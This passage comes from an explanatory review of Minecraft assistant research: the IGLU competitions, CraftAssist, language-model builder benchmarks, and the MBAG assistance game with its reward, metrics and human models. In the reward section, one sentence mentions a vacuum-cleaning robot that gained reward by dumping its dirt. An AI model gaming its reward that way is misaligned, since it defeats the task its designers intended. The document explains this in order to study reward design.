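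Suppose the architect wants three red blocks in a row with a blue block on top of the left one, and the human builder places those four blocks. The model places the three red blocks correctly but adds a fourth at the right end and puts the blue block on top of the third red one. Three of the model's five blocks match the human's, so P is 0.6. Three of the human's four blocks are matched, so R is 0.75, and F1 is 0.9 / 1.35, or 0.67.

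Jayannavar and colleagues add separate scores for colour and location to show where a model goes wrong. If only the colours count, the example's F1 rises to 0.89, because the model used four red blocks and one blue against the human's three and one, giving a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1. If only the positions count, F1 stays at 0.67. The researchers' 2020 neural network shows the same weakness in a more extreme form. On the cleaned test set of *BAP v2*, it scores 62.4 per cent for colour, 27.7 for location and 27.3 overall, so nearly all of its trouble is with where it places blocks.

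F1 can also unfairly penalize a structure for its position. If the model builds a perfect copy one block to the right, only two of the four blocks coincide with the human's, and the score is 0.5. When the region is empty and the instruction names no position, the copy is just as good as the original. In these cases, Jayannavar and colleagues shift and rotate the model's structure to the best match before scoring it, which raises the score to 1.

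### CraftAssist and the case for a conversation

Facebook's CraftAssist programme, also from 2019, aimed to build an assistant for ordinary players. It released code and data for a Minecraft bot that people instruct through the game's chat. As well as scripting the bot's actions, Szlam and colleagues planned to concentrate on common requests, so that the bot could be useful long before it could handle every request.

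They also wanted players to be able to specify a task over several turns. In one imagined exchange, the assistant is building a tower when the player tells it to stop and make every other block red. The assistant has to recognise that "stop" means a change of plan rather than the end of the job. If it does not know what "every other" means, it asks, and the player demonstrates with a stack of alternating colours. Szlam and colleagues considered this beyond the technology of the time. They also wanted the assistant to choose highly informative questions and avoid pestering the player.

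IGLU used CraftAssist's block world to collect its data, and MBAG takes its target houses from a CraftAssist dataset.

### IGLU 2021: a random agent wins

The organisers of the first competition planned a task for programs that play the architect, one for "silent" builders that cannot ask questions, and one for "interactive" builders that can. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that they postponed the interactive builder task because they judged it too difficult. No team beat the baseline for the architect, so the main results concern the silent builder.

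The builder agent received a small image of the world, its position and inventory, a map of the blocks in the region, and the conversation. During reinforcement learning, the environment compared the agent's structure with the target in every position and rotation and kept the best match. The reward was +2 for an action that increased the number of matching blocks and −2 for one that reduced it. If the match did not change, the reward was −1 for placing a block and +1 for removing one. The organisers' baselines each learned a single target structure, so they did not need the instructions, and the better ones placed about 12 of 18 blocks correctly.

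Thirty-seven participants registered and made 96 submissions. The winning team, Hybrid Intelligence, had a completion rate of 0.365 with an agent that acted at random. Its one improvement on random action was a classifier that picked out the colours mentioned in the chat, so that the agent mostly chose blocks of those colours. NeuroAI came second with 0.34 and a much more ambitious design. The team used a language model to predict the target structure from the conversation, then trained a policy with PPO to build it.

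The scoring rule probably helped the random agent. Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2022) explain in *IGLU 2022* that the first competition took the best score an agent reached at any moment of an episode, which favoured behaviour such as choosing actions uniformly at random. Suppose the target has four blocks, and after three placements a random agent has two of them right, for an F1 of 0.57. By the end it has placed 20 blocks, three of them correctly, and its F1 is 0.25. The old rule would have given it 0.57. In 2022 the organisers scored only the final structure.

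The rule does not explain everything, though, because three human judges also strongly preferred the winner. They watched pairs of videos in which the two agents responded to the same instruction, without knowing which agent was which. NeuroAI's agent evidently did little that looked like following instructions.

### IGLU 2022: more data and a faster world

For the second competition, the organisers replaced Minecraft with a simplified imitation written in Python. It ran at 17,000 steps a second without images, 85 times as fast as before, and at 4,000 with them, 20 times as fast. They needed the speed because a builder must practise an enormous amount to learn to make any structure, not just one it has memorised.

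The organisers also changed how they collected instructions. In 2021 people had played whole games in turns, which was slow. The organisers' first report lists 47 completed games, and the version they released later has 127. In 2022 one worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk received a half-finished structure, spent one minute changing it freely, and then wrote an instruction that would let someone else make the same change. A second worker tried to follow the instruction or, if it was unclear, asked a question. A compass on the ground let both workers say "north" instead of "left", which removed much of the confusion about viewpoint. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports 8,136 instructions collected this way.

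The organisers planned a builder that would interpret instructions and build in separate steps. One part of the system would turn the words into a target grid, a simple rule would choose the next block from the grid, and a policy trained with PPO would place or remove that block. The policy received a reward of 1 for the exact position, which fell quickly with distance, and an extra 0.5 for placing a correct block under the agent's feet, which helped it build upwards. Kiseleva and colleagues trained the policy for a billion steps in 15 hours on a single graphics processor.

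The result shows that much of the difficulty had nothing to do with language. Given the exact target, the policy handled a single block in almost 90 per cent of episodes but finished the whole structure in only 25 per cent of trials. Small failure rates compound, so if each block succeeded independently nine times in ten, a 13-block structure would be correct about a quarter of the time. Scripted placement, which Szlam and colleagues had recommended, would avoid most of these failures but would leave the learning of motor skills out of the contest.

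Scores were low with real instructions. The organisers ran each agent twice on 96 unseen tasks. They also recruited people to play live with the best two entries and the organisers' baseline, MHB. Each person played the same task with two anonymous agents and then named the better one.

| 2022 builder | F1 on unseen tasks | Live comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent | 0.254 | 17 of 30 |
| MHB-Pegasus | 0.178 | 13 of 32 |
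| MHB (baseline) | 0.150 | 15 of 28 |

Mohanty and colleagues see a correlation between people's preferences and the F1 scores. Brain Agent led on both, but people preferred the baseline to MHB-Pegasus by nine games to six, the reverse of the F1 order. With only 45 comparisons in total, neither result is strong evidence. The players' written comments are more informative. None of the agents completed the task to the players' satisfaction, and players complained that the agents failed to respond, placed blocks inaccurately and ignored their requests. Players also gave very specific corrections, such as moving something by a block, and F1 can't show whether an agent is good at following those.

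### Deciding when to ask, and what

The 2022 competition had a separate language task built on the questions the second group of workers had asked. These workers found 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions unclear, about 13 per cent. Most of their questions were about the colour of the blocks, the direction, the number, or which existing blocks to change.

In the first part of the task, a model predicts whether an instruction needs a clarifying question. A model that always answered "no" would be right 87 per cent of the time, so the organisers used macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for clear and unclear instructions. On the 1,293 test instructions in the released data, of which 164 are unclear, that model would score 0.93 on the clear ones and 0 on the unclear ones, for an average of 0.47. The three best teams averaged 0.76.

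In the second part, the model ranks a pool of questions that people had asked, aiming to put the right one first. The organisers first intended models to write their own questions, but there may be many good questions about one instruction, which makes a written question hard to score. Rankings are scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across instructions of 1 if the right question is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The top three teams achieved 0.58, the same score as ranking the right question first, second and fourth on three instructions.

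These figures are harder to interpret because people disagree about which instructions are unclear. When three people re-examined 100 of the instructions, their agreement was only "fair" on the usual scale, so a model may lose points for a judgement that many people would share. The competition also tested asking questions separately from building, so a model that flagged an unclear instruction received no answer, and no score measured whether an answer would have led to a better structure.

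Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023) explored a more interactive version of the IGLU task in *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents Through Help Feedback*. The person gives the agent an instruction at the start and also helps it during the task.

### Language models as builders

Large language models have since improved on the 2020 network at predicting the builder's actions, but a large gap remains. The network scored 21.2 per cent on the original test. GPT-4 scored 39.0 per cent with a few examples in its prompt, and Nebula, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on the corpus, scored 39.2 per cent.

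Jayannavar and colleagues then found that part of the test was impossible. They checked all 1,616 items by hand and discarded 461, including 418 with an unclear context, where the architect had left out something essential or the builder had started without a new instruction. On the remaining items, which included 149 corrected structures, their own model, Llama-CRAFTS, scored 53.0, about 6 points more than Nebula.

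The cleaning makes sense for a test of following instructions, because nobody can say which answer is right when the context doesn't determine it. But it removes a quarter of what builders did when working with another person, and in those moments an assistant would have to guess, wait or ask.

Llama-CRAFTS differs from Nebula in two ways. Its text input describes the state of the game more fully, and its training includes artificial dialogues from simulators the researchers wrote. A simulator picks some blocks or a simple shape to build, chooses a place for the builder to stand, and fills in a template with the spatial relation as seen from there. Sometimes it omits a detail, such as the colour, and adds a question and an answer. Models trained only on the human dialogues did badly on these much simpler dialogues, which suggests that they had never properly learned what "to the left of"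 means. The two changes helped most when used together.

*BAP v2* compares each model with one human's actions, whereas *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose its own design. Its 723 construction problems are based on scenarios by a civil engineering academic. They include a two-storey concrete frame with stairs, a house with a given number of bedrooms, and an arch bridge with room for a boat to pass. Many different structures would satisfy each instruction. The language model plans the work and writes code that controls a player in Minecraft, and a program checks the result.

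For an arch bridge, one check follows the connections between blocks to make sure none floats, and another tests whether the surfaces curve. A physical simulation estimates the peak stress in the structure. The stability score is the peak stress in a good reference design divided by the peak stress in the model's design, capped at 1. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to support a flat roof on five columns, it placed the middle column against another one. The peak stress was about 140 megapascals, compared with 60 for evenly spaced columns, so the score would be 0.43.

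The table gives the percentages for four models. The people were two graduates in construction engineering, who worked on a sample of 25 problems.

| Builder | All pass-or-fail checks for a problem | Material | Shape | Size | No floating blocks | Structural stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 90 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 91.7 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39.6 | 92.7 | 53.4 | 77.0 | 68.3 | 50.7 |
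| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3 | 70.4 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 92.0 | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6 | 84.5 | 55.8 | 68.1 | 85.0 | 57.1 |
| Llama 4 | 0.4 | 27.0 | 22.2 | 3.2 | 77.8 | 25.0 |

The three stronger models usually choose the right material but get the shape right only about half the time. Builder action prediction has the same imbalance between colour and location. Asking the models to think step by step made no measurable difference, but a prompt about placement order shortened their routes. They did better than people on problems that reduced to arithmetic. For example, the largest closed cabin that can be built with 56 planks is a hollow cube, since 4³ − 2³ = 56. Models often found this solution immediately, while neither human participant found it.

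Some of the figures need careful interpretation. GPT-5 mini scores 68.6 per cent for building in a sensible order when Lee and colleagues count by instruction, but 98.1 per cent when they count by whole problem, which ought to be the stricter method. The models worked from text alone, without seeing what they had built, and the results changed considerably with the wording of the system prompt. All four models date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

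Lee and colleagues wrote down what counts as success, an approach BASALT's organisers had rejected. They acknowledge that a structure can pass every check and still be poor, and that the checks are only good at catching clear failures. That is enough for testing models that fail often. Lee and colleagues also suggest using the checks as a reward for reinforcement learning, which would bring back the risk that BASALT was meant to avoid.

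Neither benchmark involves a live partner. *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary play by using requests that players wrote, covering building, farming and mining. The agent makes a plan, may ask one round of clarification, and then acts through the same kind of programming interface that MineCEraft uses. It has a small memory, and a policy limits what it may know about the world. The evaluation uses only evidence in the game world, so an agent cannot pass by claiming to have finished. The researchers used the framework to study how GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fails. The framework's main advance over IGLU is that the agent asks questions and acts within the same task.

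### An instruction compared with an assistance game

Current language models can thus turn a clear instruction into roughly the right blocks, but they often put them in the wrong places. An assistant that has to discover the goal faces a different problem, even with the same blocks and grid.

In IGLU, the instruction states most of the goal. The 2022 workers wrote their instructions after building the structure, for a stranger who would have to reproduce it, and other workers judged 87 per cent of these instructions clear. In MBAG, the assistant starts with no statement of the goal. The difference is one of degree, because an assistance game can treat an instruction as one more human action. The assistant would update its beliefs as it does when the player digs, multiplying its belief in each goal θ by the probability that a person with that goal would say those words. One sentence could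 rule out more houses than several minutes of digging, before anyone had placed a block.

IGLU and MBAG also divide the labour differently. In IGLU the builder does all the building, and the architect cannot place a block even when that would be quicker than explaining. F1 measures how closely the builder's output matches the target but not how much the architect had to do, so an agent that needs twenty messages to build a wall of twelve blocks can still score 1. In MBAG both players build, so the human can finish alone if the assistant is useless, and one of the measures is how many blocks the human has to place or break.

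IGLU has language and questions, and MBAG has neither. An architect in IGLU can say that two parts overlap too much, while a player in MBAG can only break the offending blocks and hope the assistant draws the right conclusion. If the assistant is unsure, it can wait for more evidence or place a block and see whether the player removes it, which is a clumsy way of asking and wastes the player's time.

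The assistance game could in turn give the assistant in IGLU's language task a reason for asking or not asking, which the task lacks. Suppose the builder wants either a short house or a long one, and the disputed strip of foundation is four blocks long. If both houses are equally likely, digging the strip has an expected reward of 0, and so does leaving it alone. If the assistant asks first and gets a truthful answer, it digs only when the house is long, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 4 = 2. It should therefore ask as long as the interruption lowers the reward by less than 2. After the builder has continued straight for two blocks, the assistant's probability for the long house is about 0.94. The expected reward is now 3.53 for digging without asking and 3.76 for asking first, so the assistant should ask only if the interruption lowers the reward by less than about 0.24.

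IGLU's classifiers instead learn from workers who marked instructions as unclear regardless of the stakes or how many questions had already been asked. To apply the calculation in practice, a designer would need a human model that predicts what people say and how they answer questions, as well as how they build.

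## Hiding the goal: the Minecraft Building Assistance Game

Laidlaw and colleagues created MBAG because earlier assistance games were very small. Most had about ten possible goals or fewer, took place on small two-dimensional grids, and gave the players artificial goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

The researchers wanted the new game to have a huge range of goals with some structure, like the preferences people have in other areas of life. They also wanted the assistant to have several ways of helping, some of which require much more knowledge of the goal than others. Finally, training agents in the game had to be affordable for a university laboratory.

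### The rules

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell contains one of ten block types, including air, and each player occupies an empty cell. At every step a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, place a block of a chosen type in a chosen cell, or break the block in a chosen cell. Players can reach only nearby cells and cannot break air, so most actions are unavailable at any step. An episode ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps.

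Both players act at the same time, so the assistant can respond to the human's action only at the next step. In the games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse, the players take turns, and the assistant sees the human's move before choosing its own.

The assistant receives the type of every block in the grid, the positions and inventories of both players, and the number of steps so far. It also receives a label on each cell showing which player last placed or broke a block there, so it can tell when the human has removed one of its blocks. The human receives all of this and the target house.

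Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions, which is more than these rules produce. There are 1,100 ways to break a block and 11,000 ways to place one, if air counts as a type that players can place, as it does in the assistant's network. Six moves and doing nothing bring the total to 12,107. The network has another 11,000 outputs for giving a block to the other player, which raise the total to 23,107. But players can give blocks only in a version of MBAG that the experiments did not use, so about 12,000 is a better figure for the game the assistant played.

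### Where the houses come from

MBAG takes its goals from a dataset of 2,586 houses that Gray, Srinet and colleagues released with their dialogue assistant in *CraftAssist* (2019). They asked crowd workers to build a house in 30 minutes and gave no other guidance. The workers played in Minecraft's creative mode, where players can fly and have unlimited blocks of several hundred types.

These houses have the mix of variety and structure that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted. *Order-Aware Generative Modeling Using the 3D-Craft Dataset* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) analysed a cleaned version of the collection, built by about 200 people. Wooden planks made up a fifth of all blocks. Builders placed 68 per cent of blocks directly beside the previous one and 94 per cent within five blocks of it, because they tended to finish one part, such as a wall, before starting another. An assistant can learn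 from such regularities, although these people designed as they built, whereas the human in MBAG copies a finished plan.

Most of the houses are too big for MBAG. Every goal must leave a gap of one cell on all sides of the grid, so a house can measure at most 9 × 8 × 8, or 576 cells. Chen and colleagues found an average of 635 blocks per house, which is more than would fill that space. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore shrink any house that is up to twice the permitted size. A house halved in every direction keeps an eighth of its volume, so it must lose much of its detail. Some houses must also lose materials, because builders used an average of 10.9 block types and MBAG has only nine apart from air.

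The researchers divide the houses into a training set and a test set, so an assistant cannot do well on the test by memorising the houses it trained on. They do not mention dividing the builders in the same way. About 200 people built the whole collection, so the same person's houses may well appear in both sets.

### How many goals there are

Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at around 10⁴⁰⁰ without showing the calculation. If each of the 576 cells could contain any of the ten types, there would be 10⁵⁷⁶ arrangements. A house with exactly n blocks has only C(576, n) × 9ⁿ, because there are C(576, n) ways to choose the filled cells and 9ⁿ ways to choose their materials. In the original collection, houses fill about a quarter of the box around them. For a 9 × 8 × 8 box, that would be 144 blocks and about 10²⁷⁷ arrangements. The count reaches 10⁴⁰⁰ at roughly 243 blocks.

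The figure is therefore reasonable as a count of block arrangements, but nearly all of these would look like random rubble. The assistant practises on far fewer, because training draws each goal from a list of fewer than 2,586 houses. Someone who knew the list could identify any house on it with 12 yes-or-no questions. Test houses are not on the list, so for those the assistant has to combine what it has learned about houses in general with what it sees the human do.

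### The reward

The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), which is the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state s into the target house θ. If s′ is the state after both players have acted, their shared reward is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

Laidlaw and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would penalize progress. They clearly intended the reverse, because they describe the reward as 1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one.

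Suppose the target is a wall of three stone blocks in a row, with a glass block on top of the middle one. The site is empty, so the distance to the target is 4. The players might proceed as follows.

| Step | Human | Assistant | Distance afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Places the left stone | Does nothing | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Places the middle stone | Places the right stone | 1 | 2 |
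| 3 | Does nothing | Places stone on top of the left block | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | Breaks that stone | Places stone on top of the middle block | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Breaks that stone | Does nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Places the glass | Does nothing | 0 | 1 |

At step 2 the assistant guesses correctly that the row continues. It then assumes the wall has a second layer of stone. At step 4 the human corrects the first mistake just as the assistant makes another. The cell above the middle block needed one action, placing the glass, but now needs two because somebody has to break the stone first.

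The rewards add up to 4, the distance at the start. Any sequence that finishes the wall gives the same total, because a wrong action loses exactly as much reward as repairing it gains. The players therefore cannot gain extra reward by repeatedly placing and breaking the same block, unlike the vacuum-cleaning robot, which gained reward by dumping its dirt.

Mistakes still matter because they cause delay. Laidlaw and colleagues train with a discount factor of 0.95, so each step's reward counts for 5 per cent less than the one before. The six steps in the table are therefore worth 3.59. A human who placed the four blocks alone in four steps would earn 3.71, slightly more than with this assistant's help.

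The reward does not penalize the human for effort. A block adds 1 to the reward whether the human or the assistant places it, so the assistant's help is valuable only because two players can finish sooner than one.

The penalty for using the wrong material is not entirely clear. In an appendix on training with PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues write that placing a block of the wrong type in a cell that belongs to the house earns 0. The edit distance implies −1, as in step 4 of the example. The published code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, also suggests −1, because its folders of human recordings have "place_wrong_reward_-1" in their names.

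The difference would affect how an assistant should behave. Suppose the assistant is certain that a cell needs a block but considers three materials equally likely. If the reward is 1 for the right material and −1 for a wrong one, guessing has an expected reward of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the assistant should wait. If the reward for a wrong material is 0, guessing has an expected reward of 1/3, so the assistant should guess, and the human will have to replace the block two times out of three.

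### Measuring the help

Laidlaw and colleagues report three measures for each assistant, averaged over many episodes:

- Overall goal % is the share of the house that the two players complete.
- Human actions is the number of blocks the human places or breaks. Moving around does not count.
- Assistant goal % is the share of the house that the assistant builds.

In the example, the overall goal is 100 per cent and the human takes five actions, one more than the wall would have needed without help. The assistant's share depends on how mistakes are counted, which the researchers do not explain. They report negative shares, including −14.4 per cent for one failed assistant, so wrong blocks must count against it. If each wrong block cancels a correct one, the assistant in the example has a share of −25 per cent, which is one correct block minus two wrong ones, divided by four.

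None of the measures is enough on its own. A low number of human actions could mean that the assistant did much of the work, or that the human ran out of time with the house half built. A good assistant should therefore reduce the number of actions the human takes while the pair completes at least as much of the house as the human would alone.

The measures also weight all blocks equally. An assistant gets the same credit for digging out a block of earth as for placing the one window the human cared about. None of the three measures includes the person's opinion of the help.

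### Help that requires little knowledge of the house, and help that requires a lot

The assistant needs to know little about the house to dig a foundation but a lot to decorate it, because the rest of the building may give no clue to what the decorations are or where they go. A roof falls in between, and the assistant can learn much of what it needs to know once the human starts building it. A video on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page shows the assistant watching the human start a roof and then continuing it while the human works elsewhere.

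Unlimited blocks make the assistant depend more on its knowledge of the house. MBAG also has a version in which players must collect their materials from a "palette", a set of blocks at one side of the world that grow back after players break them. In that version, an assistant with only a rough idea of the house could still help by fetching blocks and handing them over. Laidlaw and colleagues used unlimited blocks in their experiments to make this easy kind of help useless. The assistant can then contribute only by changing the building, and it risks making mistakes whenever it does.

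### A fast copy of Minecraft

Minecraft is slow and needs a lot of computing power, which makes it poorly suited to training agents that learn by trial and error. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore wrote a simulator in Python and C. It reproduces the parts of the game that MBAG needs, runs on a single processor core, and is about 100 times as fast as Minecraft.

Speed mattered because training the main assistant took about 8.2 million steps, spread over 500 rounds of 64 steps in each of 256 parallel worlds. Before choosing each action, the algorithm also ran 100 simulations of what might happen next. The small grid and short list of block types help keep this amount of computation manageable.

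When a person plays, the simulator connects to Minecraft through Malmo, a Microsoft modification that lets programs control a player. The human plays in an ordinary Minecraft window. The software detects each of the human's actions and converts it into the matching MBAG action, and it converts the assistant's MBAG actions into Minecraft actions. Each player has a separate copy of the game, and a setting determines which copies display the blueprint. The human can view the whole blueprint, only the blocks that can be placed next, or just the current world.

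A trained assistant thus operates under the same rules with a person as it did in the simulator, and the main change is its partner's behaviour. It also has less time to choose each action, so Laidlaw and colleagues reduce the search to 20 simulations per action, roughly what an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, an older gaming graphics card, can handle in real time.

### What the game leaves out

MBAG removes several difficulties that an assistant on an ordinary Minecraft server would face, including perception. The agents in the 2022 BASALT competition had to recognise a wall from an image, while the assistant in MBAG receives the contents of every cell, even those behind walls. Gray and colleagues, whose bot could read the map in the same way, pointed out that human players do not have this information. They advised against using it when comparing a bot's perception and motor skills with a person's.

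MBAG also leaves out Minecraft's survival mode, in which players have limited resources, must craft many of their materials and can be harmed. An assistant in survival mode might be most useful by gathering wood or keeping monsters away, and would have to weigh such jobs against building. In MBAG, the goal is always a particular arrangement of blocks.

The lack of language is a larger departure from earlier work on Minecraft assistants. Szlam and colleagues wanted to study how an assistant can learn from interaction, especially conversation. Leaving conversation out isolates the problem of learning from actions, but it also makes the assistant's task harder than it would be if a willing partner could type what they wanted.

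The goal also stays fixed throughout an episode. The human has a complete plan before placing the first block, so if the human breaks a block the assistant placed, the assistant can infer that the block was probably wrong from the start. People who design as they build can change their plans. Chen and colleagues found that the original builders sometimes did, for example by removing part of a finished wall to make room for a window. The researchers kept only the last action at each position when they prepared their data, which erased these changes, and the finished houses that MBAG uses as goals don't record them either. Training on fixed plans therefore doesn't teach an assistant that a block can become wrong after it is placed.

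## Modelling the human builder

The main assistant in MBAG trained for about 8.2 million steps. At one step a second, a person would have to play with it for 95 days without a break, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a model of a human builder instead. The model has the blueprint and builds the house, and the assistant learns to help it. An assistant trained this way will suit real players only to the extent that they build like the model.

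### Why the training partner matters

A designer could avoid human data by letting two copies of a program learn to cooperate. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. They trained some agents with copies of themselves and others with a changing population of agents. They trained a third type by PPO with a behaviour-cloned model of human players.

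Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than both alternatives, though their lead was smaller than in simulation. One agent trained with a copy of itself had learned to use only the top pot, so when a person filled the bottom pot, it waited for soup from the top one. Another player's unexpected mistake hurts both players in a cooperative game, whereas it does the agent no harm in a competitive one.

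Even a crude human model helped in these tests, but an agent that relied on it too heavily could fail. Carroll and colleagues also built a planning agent that calculated its moves from the cloned model's predictions. When they paired this agent with a second cloned model, trained on different recordings, it got stuck in loops. AssistanceZero also plans with predicted human actions, so it could have the same weakness.

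### Eighteen recorded games

To model builders in MBAG, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before, in 18 episodes. The goal in each episode was to build a house from the training set. In nine episodes the person built alone, with instructions to work quickly and efficiently. In the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The two could watch each other but had no other way to communicate.

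The researchers trained three behaviour-cloned models, one on the solo games (BC-alone), one on the assisted games (BC-with-assistant) and one on all 18 (BC-combined). This is very little data for a game with about 12,000 actions, so they created more training examples by shuffling the block types. For example, a recording of a person placing wood where the blueprint shows wood can also be used to train the model to place stone where the blueprint shows stone. They also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and makes it harder for the network to memorise the recordings.

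Laidlaw and colleagues trained two more models without human data, on the assumption that people act to earn as much reward as possible. They trained one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero, both to build houses alone. The PPO model also received a bonus for varying its choices. This approximates "Boltzmann rationality", a common model of imperfect behaviour in which people choose an action less often the worse it is.

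The last three models use piKL, which adds a search for reward to each of the three cloned models.

### Predicting people and building at their speed

To measure how well a model predicts people, the researchers used cross entropy. For n recorded human actions, it is

−(1/n) Σ log m(aᵢ),

where m(aᵢ) is the probability that the model assigned to the action the person took. Lower is better. Suppose a model gave three recorded actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, these contribute 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61, for a cross entropy of 2.23. The action the model had almost ruled out counts for more than the other two together.

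For the cloned and piKL models, Laidlaw and colleagues used cross-validation, which tests a model on recordings left out of its training. They do not say whether they left out all of a person's games or only some. If they left out only some, the scores may overstate how well the models predict people they were not trained on.

They also ran each model alone on 1,000 houses and compared its progress with that of their human subjects.

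| Human model | House built after 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% | – | – |
| PPO | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 12.23 | 12.24 |
| AlphaZero | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 6.85 | 6.52 |
| BC-alone | 8% | 13% | 30% | 58% | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| BC-with-assistant | 10% | 18% | 40% | 71% | 2.13 | 2.06 |
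| BC-combined | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| piKL-alone | 25% | 40% | 66% | 82% | 2.18 | 2.37 |
| piKL-with-assistant | 26% | 42% | 74% | 92% | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| piKL-combined | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% | 1.98 | 2.20 |

The two reward-based models build far too fast. After three minutes they have finished about four-fifths of the house, while people have built a quarter. They are also very bad at predicting what people do. If the logarithms are natural, as is standard in the software the researchers used, choosing at random among all 12,107 actions would give a cross entropy of 9.4. The PPO model scores worse than that because it gives almost no probability to many actions that people take.

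BC-combined predicts people best. Its score of 1.89 means that it typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 0.15. But after ten minutes it has built only 41 per cent of the house, half as much as people. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate, the usual weakness of behaviour cloning. Carroll and colleagues had a similar problem in Overcooked, where cloned players sometimes repeated one action forever, such as walking into each other. The researchers added a rule that made a stuck player move at random.

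Memory improved the cloned models. Without it, BC-combined's cross entropy on the solo games rose from 1.89 to 2.13, and without the player's previous action as an input it rose to 2.40. People's behaviour therefore seems to depend on more than the current blocks and the blueprint, contrary to the simplified human policy in the game's formal definition. A model with memory can also adjust to a player's skill after a few moves, so one network can represent both fast and slow builders.

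piKL-combined comes closest overall. Its progress is within five percentage points of people's at every time in the table, and its cross entropy is only slightly worse than BC-combined's. The figures for people come from a small group, so the remaining differences mean little.

### How piKL combines imitation with search

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL to create a strong but still recognisably human player for games such as chess and Diplomacy. Networks that imitate strong players tend to play worse than those players, while programs trained only to win often make moves that people find strange.

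In MBAG, piKL runs Monte Carlo tree search with the cloned model's predictions as a guide. Each simulation tries the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c τ(s, a) √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Here Q(s, a) is the average reward that earlier simulations found after action a, and τ(s, a) is the probability that the cloned model assigns to a. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and the sum runs over all actions b. The second term favours actions that a person would probably take, and it shrinks for an action each time the search tries it. The search constant c, written c_PUCT in the papers, sets the weight of this term relative to reward.

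After many simulations, the search approximately finds the policy π that maximises

Σ Q(s, a) π(a) − λ D(τ ‖ π),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from the cloned policy τ. For a given number of simulations, λ grows with c.

Suppose the player can either place a useful block, worth 1, or wander off, worth 0, and the cloned model gives these actions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of placing the block rises to only 0.22 when λ is 10, but to 0.45 when λ is 1 and 0.92 when λ is 0.1. The modelled player therefore behaves like the cloned one when c is very large, and only pursues reward when c is near zero.

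Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values for piKL-combined.

| Search constant c | Built after 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | Cross entropy, alone | Cross entropy, with helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% | – | – |
| 10 | 39% | 60% | 82% | 92% | 2.28 | 2.61 |
| 30 | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% | 1.98 | 2.20 |
| 50 | 21% | 36% | 65% | 88% | 1.91 | 2.08 |

With c at 10, the model starts much faster than people and predicts them less well. With c at 50, it predicts them almost as well as BC-combined but builds too slowly. The researchers chose 30 as a compromise, partly to match people's building speed, so the close match in speed is not independent evidence that the model builds the way people do.

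In chess, search had improved both strength and prediction at once. The best imitation model that Jacob and colleagues tested, for players rated around 1900, predicted 53.2 per cent of moves correctly. Search raised this to 54.3 per cent with c at 2 but lowered it to 52.4 per cent with c at 0.5. In MBAG, search always made prediction slightly worse. One possible reason is that good chess players plan ahead, so a model that also plans matches their moves better, whereas copying a visible blueprint takes little planning. The MBAG version also lacked the learned estimate of future value that Jacob and colleagues used in chess.

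The search gives zero probability to any action it never tries, and the cross entropy becomes infinite if the human takes even one such action. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used a formula for the policy that the search would approach after endless simulations, which gives every action a nonzero probability. They also used this version of the method to train assistants.

With a single value of c, every modelled player balances habit and reward in the same way. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) instead samples the strength of the pull towards the cloned policy from a range, to represent players of different skill. In MBAG, such variety can come only from the cloned network's memory.

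### Training with one model and testing with another

A human model that predicts well is not necessarily a good partner for training an assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight, for 100 episodes per pair. An assistant that helps only the model it trained with has probably learned that model's quirks.

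With an assistant's help, the human model in most pairs placed or broke fewer blocks than it did alone, and the pair completed at least as much of the house. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best on both measures, and those trained with the PPO or AlphaZero models did worst. The researchers chose piKL-combined for their main assistant.

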